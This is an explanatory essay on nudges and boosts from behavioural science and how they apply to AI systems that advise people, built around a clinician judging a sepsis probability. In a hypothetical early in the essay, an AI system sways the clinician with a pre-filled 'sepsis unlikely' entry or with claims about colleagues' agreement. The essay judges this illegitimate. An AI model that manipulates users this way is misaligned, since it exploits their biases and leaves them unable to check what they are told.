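# Nudges and boosts as models for how AI may legitimately influence human judgment

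## The two models and the problem they are meant to solve

Nudging and boosting are two ways of influencing human judgment that come from the behavioural sciences. A nudge changes how options or information are presented so that more people choose a particular answer, while leaving every other answer open. A boost improves a person's own ability to judge and lets her decide whether to use it. Economists, lawyers and psychologists developed both for public policy, in areas such as pensions, diet and medical tests. The two ideas are now relevant to AI systems, which advise very large numbers of people and will sometimes be right about things those people find hard to believe or do not want to hear.

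Suppose a man arrives at an outpatient clinic with a high fever, chills and skin lesions. These are typical symptoms of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the clinician's intuition is that he probably has it. An AI system with access to the clinic's records puts the probability at 47 percent, slightly less likely than not. The clinic, its records and the figure come from a training exercise that *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025) reproduces to show how people can learn to reason about probabilities; the AI system is added here. Assume that the system's estimate is right. The clinician may still sensibly treat him, since treatment can make sense at much lower probabilities. The disagreement is about what she should believe, and about how an adviser with the right answer may persuade her.

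The system could give her only the figure. The figure would be true but conflict with her experience, and she would have no particular reason to trust it over that experience.

Or it could arrange the presentation so that she accepts the figure. It might fill in "sepsis unlikely" on the patient's form in advance, so that she has to overwrite the entry to disagree, or mention that most of her colleagues accepted its estimates last month. Both could be accurate, and both could sway her without helping her understand the patient any better.

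It could also help her see why the figure is true. She can count the clinic's past patients in a minute once someone has sorted them the right way. The system might do the sorting for her, or it might ask how many of last year's walk-in patients turned out to have sepsis and let her work out the rest. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues for the questioning approach, in which AI systems prompt open-ended inquiry instead of steering users along a predetermined path.

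### Four terms

Choice architecture is the setting in which people meet options or information, including the order, defaults and wording. The standard illustration is a company cafeteria whose director discovers that the order of the dishes affects what people eat. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, point out that she cannot avoid influencing their choices. She may arrange the food to make her customers healthier, at random, or to make them as fat as possible, but it has to be in some order. The AI system in the clinic is in much the same position. Even the bare figure has to be worded somehow ("a 47 percent chance of sepsis" or "a 53 percent chance of something else"), and a clinician may well interpret the two wordings differently.

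A nudge is a change in the setting in which people choose that predictably shifts what they do, without removing any option or significantly changing their incentives, and that they can easily avoid. This is close to the definition that Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, gave in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because it removes an option. The way a statistic is presented can also be a nudge. Many countries send women over 50 a letter with a screening appointment already booked, and the letters and leaflets often state that early detection cuts deaths from breast cancer by 20 percent. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, notes that the same result amounts to a fall from about 5 deaths in 1,000 women to 4 over ten years. Both figures are true, but the letters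 use the one that looks more impressive, and he classes this as a nudge alongside the booked appointment.

A boost is an intervention that improves a person's competence to judge or choose, and that she can decline. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), who gave the term its usual definition, add that a boost's purpose must be transparent to the person, because she cannot decide whether to accept an offer she does not understand. They give the example of people who run very small businesses and lose track of which money belongs to the shop and which to the household. An accounting course would teach them to calculate profits. The boost instead teaches them to keep the money in two drawers and move cash between them only with a written IOU. At the end of the month, the owner counts the business drawer and knows what she has earned.

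Nudges and boosts can draw on the same psychology. A cafeteria director who puts the cake out of reach is nudging her customers. Someone who hides her own chocolate because she has learned that people tend to eat food they can see is using a skill. Herzog and Hertwig call this self-nudging and count it as a boost, since she knows what she is doing and can fetch the chocolate whenever she likes.

Libertarian paternalism holds that institutions may legitimately nudge people towards what those people would judge better for themselves, provided they can easily opt out. The usual example is automatic enrolment in a workplace pension, where employees join the plan unless they fill in a form to opt out. Thaler and Sunstein call this paternalistic because the employer picks the default for the employees' benefit, and libertarian because nobody has to stay in. They judge benefit by the choices people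 would make with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower, which may differ from the choices people actually make. Many economists thought the name was contradictory, and Thaler and Sunstein answered them in a longer article that year, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003).

Nudging is a technique that can be used without the philosophy that defends it. Advertisers nudged people to sell them things long before anyone wrote a defence of the practice, and an AI system could nudge for its user's good, for its operator's profit, or by accident. The line between nudges and boosts is also less clear than their definitions suggest. Sunstein counts warnings, labels and disclosures as "educative nudges", and these overlap with the simpler boosts. Whether the distinction matters morally is disputed.

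### Two pictures of the mind

Which intervention seems sensible depends partly on why one thinks the clinician went wrong, and psychologists fall into two camps on that question. Both start from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people make decisions with limited time, knowledge and computing power, but they disagree about how well people manage under those limits.

The heuristics-and-biases programme of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studies errors in human judgment. A heuristic is a mental rule of thumb that replaces a hard question with an easier one. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe a man called Steve, who is shy, tidy and fond of detail, and ask whether he is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. People judge by how much Steve resembles a librarian and give little weight to the fact that there are far more farmers than librarians.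 They neglect the base rate, which is how common something is in the population.

One of their experiments shows how complete the neglect can be. Participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely it was that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Half were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half were told 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The odds that a sketch described an engineer were therefore 7 to 3 for the first half and 3 to 7 for the second before anyone read it. A given sketch is equally good evidence in both cases, so it should multiply both odds by the same factor, leaving the first (7/3)², or about 5.4, times as high as the second. But the two groups gave essentially the same answers. People used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch, but when they read one written to be useless, they ignored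 the proportions and guessed fifty-fifty.

On this account, the clinician makes the same mistake people make about Steve. Fever, chills and lesions resemble sepsis, so she overlooks how few walk-in patients have it. Kahneman later described the mind as two systems, a fast, intuitive one that makes such errors and a slow, deliberate one that could correct them but often does not. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff trace nudging to this view of the mind. If errors are predictable and hard to train away, a planner can put them to use. For example, the inertia that stops people from joining a pension plan will also keep them in one if they are enrolled by default. An adviser who thinks this way will put the right number where the clinician will use it, and spend little time on how she reasons.

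The simple-heuristics programme, which Gerd Gigerenzer leads with colleagues in Berlin, starts from what rules of thumb do well. *Why Heuristics Work* describes the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of simple strategies that each suit some problems and fail on others. Gigerenzer calls the fit between a strategy and its environment ecological rationality. His favourite illustration is Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel Prize for working out how to divide money optimally among investments but split his own retirement savings equally. When researchers compared equal division with twelve optimising methods on seven investment problems, none of the twelve did better. The optimising methods have to estimate their parameters from noisy past returns, and with 50 assets they would need about 500 years of data to outperform equal division. In medicine, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) present a decision tree that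 sorts incoming heart attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes-or-no questions, about blood pressure, age and an abnormally fast heartbeat.

Members of this camp accept that people make mistakes in experiments like those with Steve and the engineers, but they put much of the blame on the set-up. Herzog and Hertwig observe that studies in the 1950s and 1960s usually gave people repeated practice and feedback, and that psychologists at the time concluded that the mind was a fairly good intuitive statistician. The heuristics-and-biases experiments mostly used written scenarios and gave people little chance to learn. On this account, the clinician's abilities are adequate, but she received the information in a form that makes it hard to apply them. The remedy is to change the form, or to teach her to change it herself.

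Gigerenzer also denies that responding to wording is always a mistake. In one experiment he cites, people pour half the water from a full glass into an empty one and are then asked to move the "half-empty" glass. Most pick up the glass that used to be full, because they correctly take the phrase as information about the past. Similarly, a clinician may reasonably take the way an AI system phrases a probability as a hint about what the system knows. A phrasing chosen only for its effect on her would exploit that reasonable inference.

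Neither picture requires a particular policy. Gigerenzer says he doesn't object to nudging itself, only to justifying it by people's supposed irrationality and to the suggestion that errors of reasoning are like optical illusions, which people can't be taught not to see. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff hold that boosting requires no theory of the mind beyond the assumption that its skills can improve. Someone could doubt clinicians' statistical skills and still object to the form that fills in automatically.

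### Hard to understand, hard to accept

A person may resist a true statement for two different reasons. It may be counterintuitive, so that she would happily believe it if she could see how it could be true. Or it may be unwelcome, so that she may see how it could be true but wish it weren't.

Tversky and Kahneman give a pure example of a counterintuitive truth. They described a town with two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, and asked students which would record more days in a year on which over 60 percent of the babies were boys. Of the 95 students who answered, 53 said the two would be about the same. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples tend to stray further from the average. The wrong answer seems right even though nobody is attached to it.

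Some truths are easy to understand but unwelcome. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness that went unnoticed, and who asks an AI system whether she could have done anything differently. The document steers the model away from the comforting falsehood that nothing could have been done, but lets it choose what to emphasise, for instance that hindsight gives a clarity she did not have at the time.

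The two kinds of resistance give an adviser different things to work on. According to Herzog and Hertwig, a boost is unlikely to work unless a person has both the ability and the motivation to develop the competence. A lesson in probability could help a student puzzled by the two hospitals, who lacks only the insight, but it would be out of place for the grieving owner, who has no such gap in understanding.

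Real cases mix the two. The clinician may not see why the probability is below one half, and she may also have told the patient's family ten minutes earlier that it was sepsis. In either case she tells the AI system that the number looks wrong, and the system has to guess why she doesn't believe it.

### What makes influence legitimate

Call influence legitimate if the person on the receiving end could know about it, refuse it and check it.

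To know about an influence, a person must understand its effect as well as notice it. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff distinguish the ability to spot a default from the ability to spot how it is changing one's behaviour. A clinician who sees that a form came pre-filled may still have no idea how much that moved her. It is also harder to refuse an influence on one's beliefs than a pension default, which a person can reject by sending back a form. The clinician can decline to enter the system's estimate in the patient's record, but she cannot choose whether learning that her colleagues agreed with it sways her.

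The requirement that she be able to check matters more for an adviser on facts than for a cafeteria. She must be able to examine the grounds for the claim, here the records and the counting, and find any mistake. Anthropic sets a similar limit for its models. They may change people's minds by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations or arguing well, and may appeal to emotion when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but they may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The same document asks them to point out things people might not want to hear, so the limit doesn't justify staying silent.

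All three conditions concern the means of persuasion, so a system can be right and still fail them. If it uses a default the clinician never notices to get her to accept the correct sepsis probability, it has influenced her illegitimately, even though her belief is true. A system that gets the probability wrong but shows her the counting behind it has met the conditions, and she has a fair chance of catching the error.

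## How nudges work and the transparency and publicity tests they must pass

Whether a person can know about a nudge and refuse it depends on which habits of mind the nudge relies on. Save More Tomorrow, a pension plan designed by the economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, is a useful example because nearly every feature relies on a different habit.

### Save More Tomorrow, feature by feature

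The Save More Tomorrow plan is meant for employees who want to save more but never get round to it. Thaler and Benartzi (2001) cite a survey of members of American workplace pension plans, two-thirds of whom thought they were saving too little. About a third of that group said they would raise their contributions in the next few months, but four months later 86 percent of those who said so had changed nothing.

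An employee who joins Save More Tomorrow agrees to put part of her future pay rises into her pension. Her employer makes the offer well before the next rise because a sacrifice looks smaller when it is months away. This is an effect of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to costs and benefits that are close at hand. In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008), the philosopher Luc Bovens compares the scheme to Augustine's prayer to be made chaste, but not yet.

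The higher contribution starts with the first pay packet after the rise, so the worker's take-home pay never visibly drops. This relies on loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss about twice as strongly as a gain of the same size. At the first company to try the plan, hourly workers' rises averaged 3.25 percent and each rise added three percentage points to their contributions. Suppose a worker there earns $1,000 a week and saves 3.5 percent, leaving her $965 before tax. After the rise she earns $1,032.50, saves 6.5 percent and has $965.39 left. Prices have probably gone up, so she can buy a little less, but people tend to judge their pay by the number on the payslip.

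Her contribution then goes up with every later pay rise until it reaches a preset maximum. She doesn't have to make another decision, so inertia now keeps her in the plan. She can leave at any time, which makes the plan a nudge rather than a binding contract. Thaler and Benartzi expected this freedom to make people more comfortable about joining.

The first company, a midsize manufacturer, introduced the plan in 1998. A financial consultant met 286 employees and proposed that they save more right away, limiting the increase to 5 percent for anyone who seemed reluctant. Of these, 79 agreed. He offered the other 207 Save More Tomorrow instead, and 162 joined. Four of them dropped out before the second pay rise and another 29 before the third, but all 33 kept the increases they had already made. Over 28 months the joiners' average savings rose from 3.5 to 11.6 percent of pay, while the average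 for the 79 who took the consultant's advice rose from 4.4 to 8.7 percent.

These figures probably overstate the plan's effect, because employees were not randomly assigned to it and the averages cover only people who stayed with the company throughout. Still, the joiners had just refused to save more, and most of them seem unlikely to have tripled their savings on their own.

### Someone has to arrange the options

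Many critics regard nudging as manipulation. A common reply is that some of it is unavoidable. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein called the anti-nudge position a "literal non-starter", and Sunstein (2016) argues in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* that choice architecture can't be eliminated. Television channels, like the dishes in the cafeteria, have to come in some order, and people are more likely to choose channel 3 than channel 150, even when switching takes almost no effort. Contract law consists largely of default rules that apply unless the parties agree otherwise, so even a government that wants to leave people alone ends up choosing defaults for them.

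The argument does defeat the objection that every possible default violates autonomy. If a new employee hands in no form, her employer must treat her as either in the pension plan or out of it.

Some influence on people's choices is unavoidable, but that doesn't make any particular arrangement acceptable. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, distinguish a setting that happens to influence people from one designed to influence them, because the designer is responsible for the result. They observe that everyone must die someday, but that this gives nobody permission to kill. Designers can also often avoid favouring an answer. Election officials can randomise the order of candidates on a ballot, and a licensing office can ask drivers to answer yes, no or undecided about organ donation instead of presuming an answer. Sunstein himself accepts that asking people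 directly is sometimes best, and he thinks officials can at least aim for neutrality between, for example, religions or political views.

The AI system in the clinic could likewise give both the chance of sepsis and the chance of something else, and it doesn't need to look for the wording that would sway the clinician most.

Defenders of nudging also point out that people remain free to choose otherwise. Hansen and Jespersen find this defence inconsistent. Governments nudge because people often fail to act on their considered preferences, but the defence relies on those same people to notice and reject any nudge they dislike. In a setting like a cafeteria queue, the freedom to choose otherwise may make little practical difference.

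### Four kinds of nudge

That freedom means more with some nudges than with others, and Hansen and Jespersen sort nudges in two ways to show this. On their account, every nudge acts on automatic thinking, which is fast and effortless. Some also engage reflective thinking, so that the person makes a deliberate choice, while others change her behaviour without her making a choice. They also call a nudge transparent if the person could reasonably be expected to work out, from the nudge itself, both what it is for and how it works.

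| | Transparent | Not transparent |
|---|---|---|
| **Engages reflective thinking** | "Look right" painted on London streets; Save More Tomorrow | Describing the risks of two treatments so that the patient prefers one of them |
| **Works on automatic behaviour alone** | Relaxing music while passengers board a plane | Removing cafeteria trays so that diners waste less food; switching organ donation from opt-in to opt-out |

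Hansen and Jespersen have few worries about the words painted on the street, because a pedestrian can read them and still look whichever way she likes. The music is a little different, since it relaxes passengers before they can decide whether to relax. Drivers also reacted before they could decide when road planners in Philadelphia painted fake speed bumps on a half-mile stretch of road. Average speeds fell from 38 to 23 miles per hour within a month, and each driver could see the trick once she had passed over it. But drivers who learn that bumps may be fake could start ignoring real ones. Hansen and Jespersen hold the planners responsible for that, and want them to be ready to defend the scheme and to give people an easy way to complain.

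An employer who removes the trays should also tell the staff what he is doing and why. On this view, slanting the description of medical risks would almost always be ruled out, because the patient believes she has made up her own mind and is held responsible for a decision that somebody else steered. Announcing in general terms that doctors sometimes do this would not be enough. Because she is responsible for this particular decision, the doctor would need her individual consent. A clinician who signs a diagnosis after reading a carefully slanted estimate is in much the same position as the patient. This matters for AI advisers because wording is their main tool.

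Some of Hansen and Jespersen's classifications are open to question. They treat a printer that defaults to double-sided pages as transparent and an opt-out organ register as not transparent, although both are defaults. That seems right, because the user sees the double-sided page come out, whereas the donor may never learn of the default. Save More Tomorrow is harder to classify. An employee can easily see that the plan is meant to make her save more, but she may not see why she was offered it three months before her pay rise, and Bovens suspects that fewer people would join if someone explained the psychology to them. The plan's purpose is transparent, but it is doubtful that its means are, and Hansen and Jespersen's definition requires both.

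### Three tests

Thaler and Sunstein's safeguard is the publicity principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. It rules out any policy that a government could not or would not defend openly to the people it governs. They recommend it to private companies too. They give a practical reason, that being found out is embarrassing, and a moral one, that officials who adopt a policy they could not defend openly treat citizens as tools, much as a liar does.

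The publicity principle requires officials to be able and willing to defend a nudge publicly, but does not require them to tell anyone about it. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch think this is too weak and want governments to tell people about nudges, even if that makes them less effective. Subliminal advertising, which flashes up images too briefly for viewers to notice, is a hard case for Thaler and Sunstein. Even if a government announced that it would use such images against obesity, they would object because people cannot monitor an influence they cannot see.

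Bovens distinguishes type transparency, where the government announces which kinds of technique it uses, from token transparency, where people can notice each instance. A government that announces its use of subliminal images has type transparency but not token transparency. Bovens requires that a watchful person could, in principle, spot each nudge, work out the intention behind it and expose it. He does not require a notice with every nudge, because he thinks that would make the nudges less effective. He wants this safeguard because a majority may vote for a government that nudges, and the minority who never wanted it need protection.

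Resistibility is about refusing a nudge rather than detecting it. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, quote the most influential definition, by the bioethicist Yashar Saghai. A person can easily resist an influence if and only if three conditions hold:

1. She has the capacity to become aware of the pressure on her to do something.
2. She has the capacity to inhibit the urge that the pressure triggers.
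3. Nothing about the influence or her circumstances significantly undermines her relatively effortless use of these two capacities.

Saghai also requires a nudge to leave people's options intact, though he is less concerned about the loss of trivial ones. In *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, he accepts that having fewer brands of toothpaste may even help people choose.

### Two nudges put to the tests

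One example of a default is a driving licence application that registers the applicant as an organ donor unless she ticks a box to opt out. A ministry could defend this publicly on the grounds that many people are willing to donate but never register, so the form passes the publicity principle. The defence need not be popular; in a survey of 952 people in Sweden and the United States that Sunstein discusses, only 42.9 percent of the Americans found opt-out donation acceptable. The form also passes Bovens's test, because a watchful applicant can see the box. Resistibility depends on where she is. At home she can read the question, notice the pull of doing nothing and tick the box, but at a busy counter, with a queue behind her and a clerk waiting, Saghai's third condition may fail.

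The other nudge is placing healthy food first in a cafeteria. In the same survey, three-quarters of the Americans and more than four-fifths of the Swedes accepted it, so a manager should have little trouble defending it. Bovens counts it as transparent in principle because anyone can see the order of the food. A diner who prefers cake can walk a few steps further along the counter.

A nudge can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a parliament debates organ donation for months and passes a law that makes everyone a donor unless they write to the authorities. The law passes the publicity principle because the government has defended it as publicly as it could. But it fails token transparency. Citizens fill in no form and receive no letter, so even a watchful person would not notice the nudge acting on her. Anyone who missed the debate would also find the nudge hard to resist.

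De Marco and Douglas describe the reverse case. Giovanni, a chief executive, wants his staff to buy the expensive, unhealthy snacks in the company cafeteria, so he secretly has the snacks moved to eye level. He could hardly defend this to his employees, so the display fails the publicity principle. But it arguably passes Bovens's test, because the shelves are in plain view and a suspicious employee could work out what he is doing.

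It also raises a problem for Saghai. Jacob, who works there, has avoided junk food for years. He looks past the snacks and picks something healthy. De Marco and Douglas say that he easily resisted the nudge, although he neither knew about it nor could readily have found out. If so, people can resist a nudge they cannot readily detect, and Saghai's first condition is wrong.

Jacob could be said to have had no temptation to resist, so De Marco and Douglas add Liliana, a colleague on a diet who is tempted by the chocolate pudding, imagines that it is mud, and leaves it. I think they are right, at least for food, that people can resist a nudge without knowing about it. If resisting a nudge required intending to defy it, an ordinary healthy-food display would count as hard to resist for a diner who walked past it and took the cake she always takes, simply because she had never heard of nudging.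 That is hard to accept. But Jacob could resist because he already knew what he wanted for lunch. Nudges aimed at beliefs are a harder case, because a clinician reading a slanted estimate is still trying to find out what to think.

None of the three tests requires that a person be able to check what she is told. An adviser on factual questions could pass all three while steering someone to a false answer, and she would be no better able to notice the mistake.

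### Do disclosed nudges still work?

Bovens thought that nudges "work best in the dark" because people tend to correct for an influence once they are aware of it. Car buyers will readily add an expensive radio to a new car, but wouldn't spend as much on the same radio a day later. Once someone points this out, they usually try to be more consistent. A diner who reads a notice explaining the order of the food might likewise correct for it. If he is right, every such notice weakens the nudge.

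Psychologists and economists have since tested this, usually by telling only some participants about the nudge. Michaelsen (2024) reviews the results in *Transparency and nudging*. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) had people fill in a hypothetical form about the treatment they would want at the end of life, with one option as the default. Telling them about the default did not remove its effect. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) used real money, with a default of giving €8 of a €10 fee to charity. Participants who were told about the default gave no less and did not find it more manipulative. Another team listed products in order of carbon footprint to encourage greener shopping, and disclosing the reason for the order made no difference either.

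Among the experiments on defaults with real stakes, Michaelsen found only one in which disclosure clearly weakened the nudge. In that experiment, the share of participants who gave away part of a 50-cent bonus fell from 62 to 50 percent. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications and found that transparency, if anything, made nudges work better.

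There are good reasons to be careful with the evidence on disclosed nudges. Many participants don't take in the disclosure. In several experiments, only about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In one pair of studies, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option even when nobody mentioned it, and almost 60 percent noticed it when a message did, so the "transparent" and "covert" groups differed less than their names suggest. The researcher is also usually the one doing the nudging, and often asks participants to answer extra survey questions unpaid. A message explaining the default may then come across as a request from the person who approves their payment. Nearly all the evidence is about defaults, which account for 105 of the 114 effects in a count that *Framing the Default* cites.

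The exceptions suggest that disclosure matters more when a nudge steers people towards something they don't want. In one experiment on choosing a flat, disclosure reduced the effect of a default that added luxury fittings, but not of one that added environmentally friendly ones. In another, it weakened a nudge towards a riskier lottery. Prompting people to think about a default can also backfire. *Thinking about default enrollment lowers vaccination intentions and public support* reports this effect for automatic enrolment for vaccination in the G7 countries.

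If disclosed nudges do work as well as hidden ones, a government can publish its methods without weakening them. But telling a person who doesn't want to be nudged about the nudge doesn't help her resist it. Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024), in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, asked 1,518 British people whether they agreed to be nudged, then set a default of donating to charity for all of them regardless. The default worked as well on those who had refused as on those who had agreed. Rules requiring AI systems to announce their nudges face the same difficulty, since a user who knows about a nudge may be just as likely to go along with it.

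### How large the effects are

All this matters less if nudges barely work, and researchers disagree about that. The most cited estimate comes from Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022), who pooled 447 effects from 212 publications. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives their average as d = 0.43, meaning the nudged groups scored 0.43 standard deviations higher than the others. If scores follow a bell curve, the average nudged person scores higher than about 67 percent of people without the nudge.

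Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and of researchers to leave the others unpublished, can inflate the average published effect. In a trial with 50 people per group, the standard error of the effect size d is about √(2/50), or 0.2. Statistical significance requires an effect of roughly 1.96 standard errors, so the trial has to observe a d of about 0.39 or more. With 5,000 people per group, 0.04 is enough. If journals mostly print significant results, small trials get published mainly when they happen to find large effects, and the published average can end up near 0.4 even if the true effect is close to zero.

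Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data later in 2022 with a method that allows for missing results. They estimated an effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14, and concluded that no evidence for nudging remained after the adjustment. On the same bell curve, 0.04 would put the average nudged person ahead of about 52 percent of the others. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, summarises an analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. It found a small positive effect on average, but the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias.

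An average effect near zero is compatible with some nudges working well, because these collections combine reminders, labels, plate sizes and pension defaults. Government nudge units in the United States also run randomised trials, most of which never reach a journal, so their records avoid the bias that arises when null results go unpublished. *How well do nudges work* reports that these trials also show statistically significant effects. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found an average gain of 1.4 percentage points in the units' trials, compared with 8.7 in those published in academic journals.

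Defaults have the strongest individual results. Thaler and Benartzi cite a company where automatic enrolment raised pension membership among newly eligible workers from 49 to 86 percent. That is an effect of about d = 1 on the scale Mertens and colleagues used, more than twice their average for all nudges. But most of the new members stayed at the preset savings rate of 3 percent, and many of them would have chosen a higher rate on their own.

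However, defaults make up 223 of the 447 effects that Mertens and colleagues collected, and *Framing the Default* reports that, after reanalysis, they showed no effect distinguishable from zero as a group. This result and the pension figures can both be right if the effect of a default depends heavily on the setting. People choosing a pension often have no firm view about the right savings rate and would rather not fill in a form. The clinician has a firm view about her patient and can overwrite "sepsis unlikely" in a few seconds, so the pension figures are a poor guide to how often she would leave it in place.

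## How boosts work, from a clearer format to a lasting skill

An adviser who wanted to boost the clinician's judgment would leave the diagnosis field blank and show her where the 47 percent comes from. In the exercise that Herzog and Hertwig reproduce, the clinic's records contain three relevant facts:

- Last year 10 percent of walk-in patients had sepsis. This is the base rate.
- Among patients with sepsis, 80 percent have these symptoms.
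- Among patients without sepsis, 10 percent have them too.

The 80 percent is the share of sepsis patients who have the symptoms. It stands out and makes sepsis look likely, but the clinician needs the share of patients with the symptoms who have sepsis, which can be very different. For example, almost every professional basketball player is tall, but hardly any tall people play professional basketball.

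Bayes' rule, which goes back to an essay by Thomas Bayes published in 1763, turns one share into the other. With P(A | B) standing for the probability of A among the cases where B holds, it reads:

P(sepsis | symptoms) = P(sepsis) × P(symptoms | sepsis) ÷ P(symptoms)

The records don't list P(symptoms), the share of all patients who have the symptoms, so she has to calculate it by adding two groups. Patients with both sepsis and the symptoms make up 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 of all patients, and those with the symptoms but no sepsis make up 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. P(symptoms) is therefore 0.17, and the probability that a patient with the symptoms has sepsis is 0.08 ÷ 0.17, or about 0.47.

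She can also get there by counting. Imagine 100 walk-in patients:

1. Ten of them have sepsis and 90 do not.
2. Of the ten with sepsis, eight have the symptoms.
3. Of the 90 without sepsis, nine have the symptoms.
4. So 17 patients have the symptoms, and eight of those 17 have sepsis.

Eight out of 17 is 47 percent. Herzog and Hertwig draw these steps as a tree, with the 100 patients at the top, branches for sepsis and no sepsis, and each branch split into patients with and without the symptoms. The tree makes it easy to see where the clinician's intuition went wrong. The symptoms are common in sepsis, but nine times as many patients don't have sepsis, and one in ten of those has the same symptoms.

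### Why counting is easier

Psychologists call these numbers natural frequencies. They are counts of cases in a single population, like those a doctor would get by keeping track of her patients. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, imagine an old physician in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people, ten of whom had a particular disease. Eight of those ten had a certain symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs only the eight and the 95 to work out that about 8 in 103 such people have the disease.

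Counting takes less arithmetic. With probabilities, the clinician has to subtract, multiply twice, add and divide, all with fractions, whereas with counts she adds eight and nine and divides once. She can also forget the base rate once she has the two counts, because they already reflect it. The eight is small because only ten patients had sepsis, and the nine is comparatively large because 90 did not.

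Counts lose this advantage when they are rescaled. "80 of every 100 patients with sepsis and 10 of every 100 without" still uses counts, but because each group is scaled to 100, they no longer show how rare sepsis is. Percentages have the same problem. In their second study, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage worded half the problems as the chances of a single person and the other half as percentages of a group. Fifteen students used a correct method 66 times out of 540 with the first wording and 60 times out of 540 with the second.

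### How many people get it right

In their first study, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. Each student attempted every problem in two versions, a week apart. An answer counted only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method, which ruled out lucky guesses. The students solved 16 percent of the problems when the information was given as probabilities and 46 percent when it was given as counts. When the problems were shortened by doing part of the arithmetic in advance, they solved 28 percent with probabilities and 50 percent with counts.

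The students' wrong answers followed a few patterns. The most common mistake was to multiply the base rate by the symptom rate and stop, which in the sepsis case would give 8 percent. Others repeated the symptom rate, which would give 80 percent, or subtracted one symptom rate from the other, which would give 80 minus 10, or 70 percent. A clinician who makes either of the last two mistakes will think sepsis likely, even if her arithmetic is correct, because she has left out the base rate.

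Later experiments were less encouraging. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) pooled 90 effects from 30 papers and found that counts help on average. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that in the full meta-analysis, published in 2017, 4 percent of people succeeded with probabilities and 24 percent with counts, so about three-quarters still failed with the better format.

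The Salzburg students may have done better because they had practice and plenty of time, averaging more than an hour on their first 15 problems. Strict scoring also makes the failure rate look worse than it might be in a clinic. Someone who answered "about half" to the sepsis question would have failed under Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's rules, though she would have been as well prepared to treat the patient as someone who answered 47 percent.

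Weber and colleagues found that many of the other three-quarters convert the counts back into probabilities and then get lost in the harder calculation. Their preferred explanation is habit. German schools teach probability with fractions and percentages, and some textbooks use them even when a problem is stated in counts. They compare this with a 1942 experiment in which Abraham Luchins taught people a roundabout way of measuring water with three jars. Most kept using it when a much simpler way would have worked, and many couldn't solve problems that required the simpler way.

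People who are bad with numbers may also get little from the format. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave questionnaires to 342 college students and found that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. An adviser who uses counts with the general public may therefore not help the people who most need a clearer explanation.

Physicians are a more promising audience, though their starting accuracy is low. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced doctors how likely a patient was to have colon cancer after a positive test for hidden blood in the stool. They all had the same three figures, a prevalence of 0.3 percent, a detection rate of 50 percent and a false alarm rate of 3 percent, but their answers ranged from 1 to 99 percent. In counts, 30 people in 10,000 have the cancer and 15 of them test positive, along with about 300 people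 who don't have it, so the right answer is about 15 in 315, or 5 percent. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians did better with counts on all four diagnostic problems they used, but that still only 46 percent of the answers were right.

An AI system would therefore often be wrong to assume that its users understand once it has shown them a count. It could check by asking the clinician for her own estimate after she has seen the tree.

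### Help with one patient, or with the next one too

The tree helps the clinician with the man in front of her. Herzog and Hertwig call this a short-term boost, because the better judgment depends on help from someone else at a particular time and place. Other examples are fact boxes, which show outcomes for men who had prostate cancer screening and men who did not, side by side, and the picture of breast-screening results published by the Harding Center for Risk Literacy in Germany. Many short-term boosts would also fit Sunstein's description of an educative nudge.

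The way a risk is presented can have serious consequences. In 1995 a British drug safety committee warned that a new type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of thrombosis. This was true, but the risk had risen from about 1 woman in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Herzog and Hertwig cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. If the committee had published the two counts, more women could have weighed an increase of 1 in 7,000 against the risks of an unwanted pregnancy.

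A short-term boost helps only with the problem at hand. If the clinician sees a patient with different symptoms tomorrow and the AI system is down, she has only percentages again. A long-term boost would teach her to draw the tree herself.

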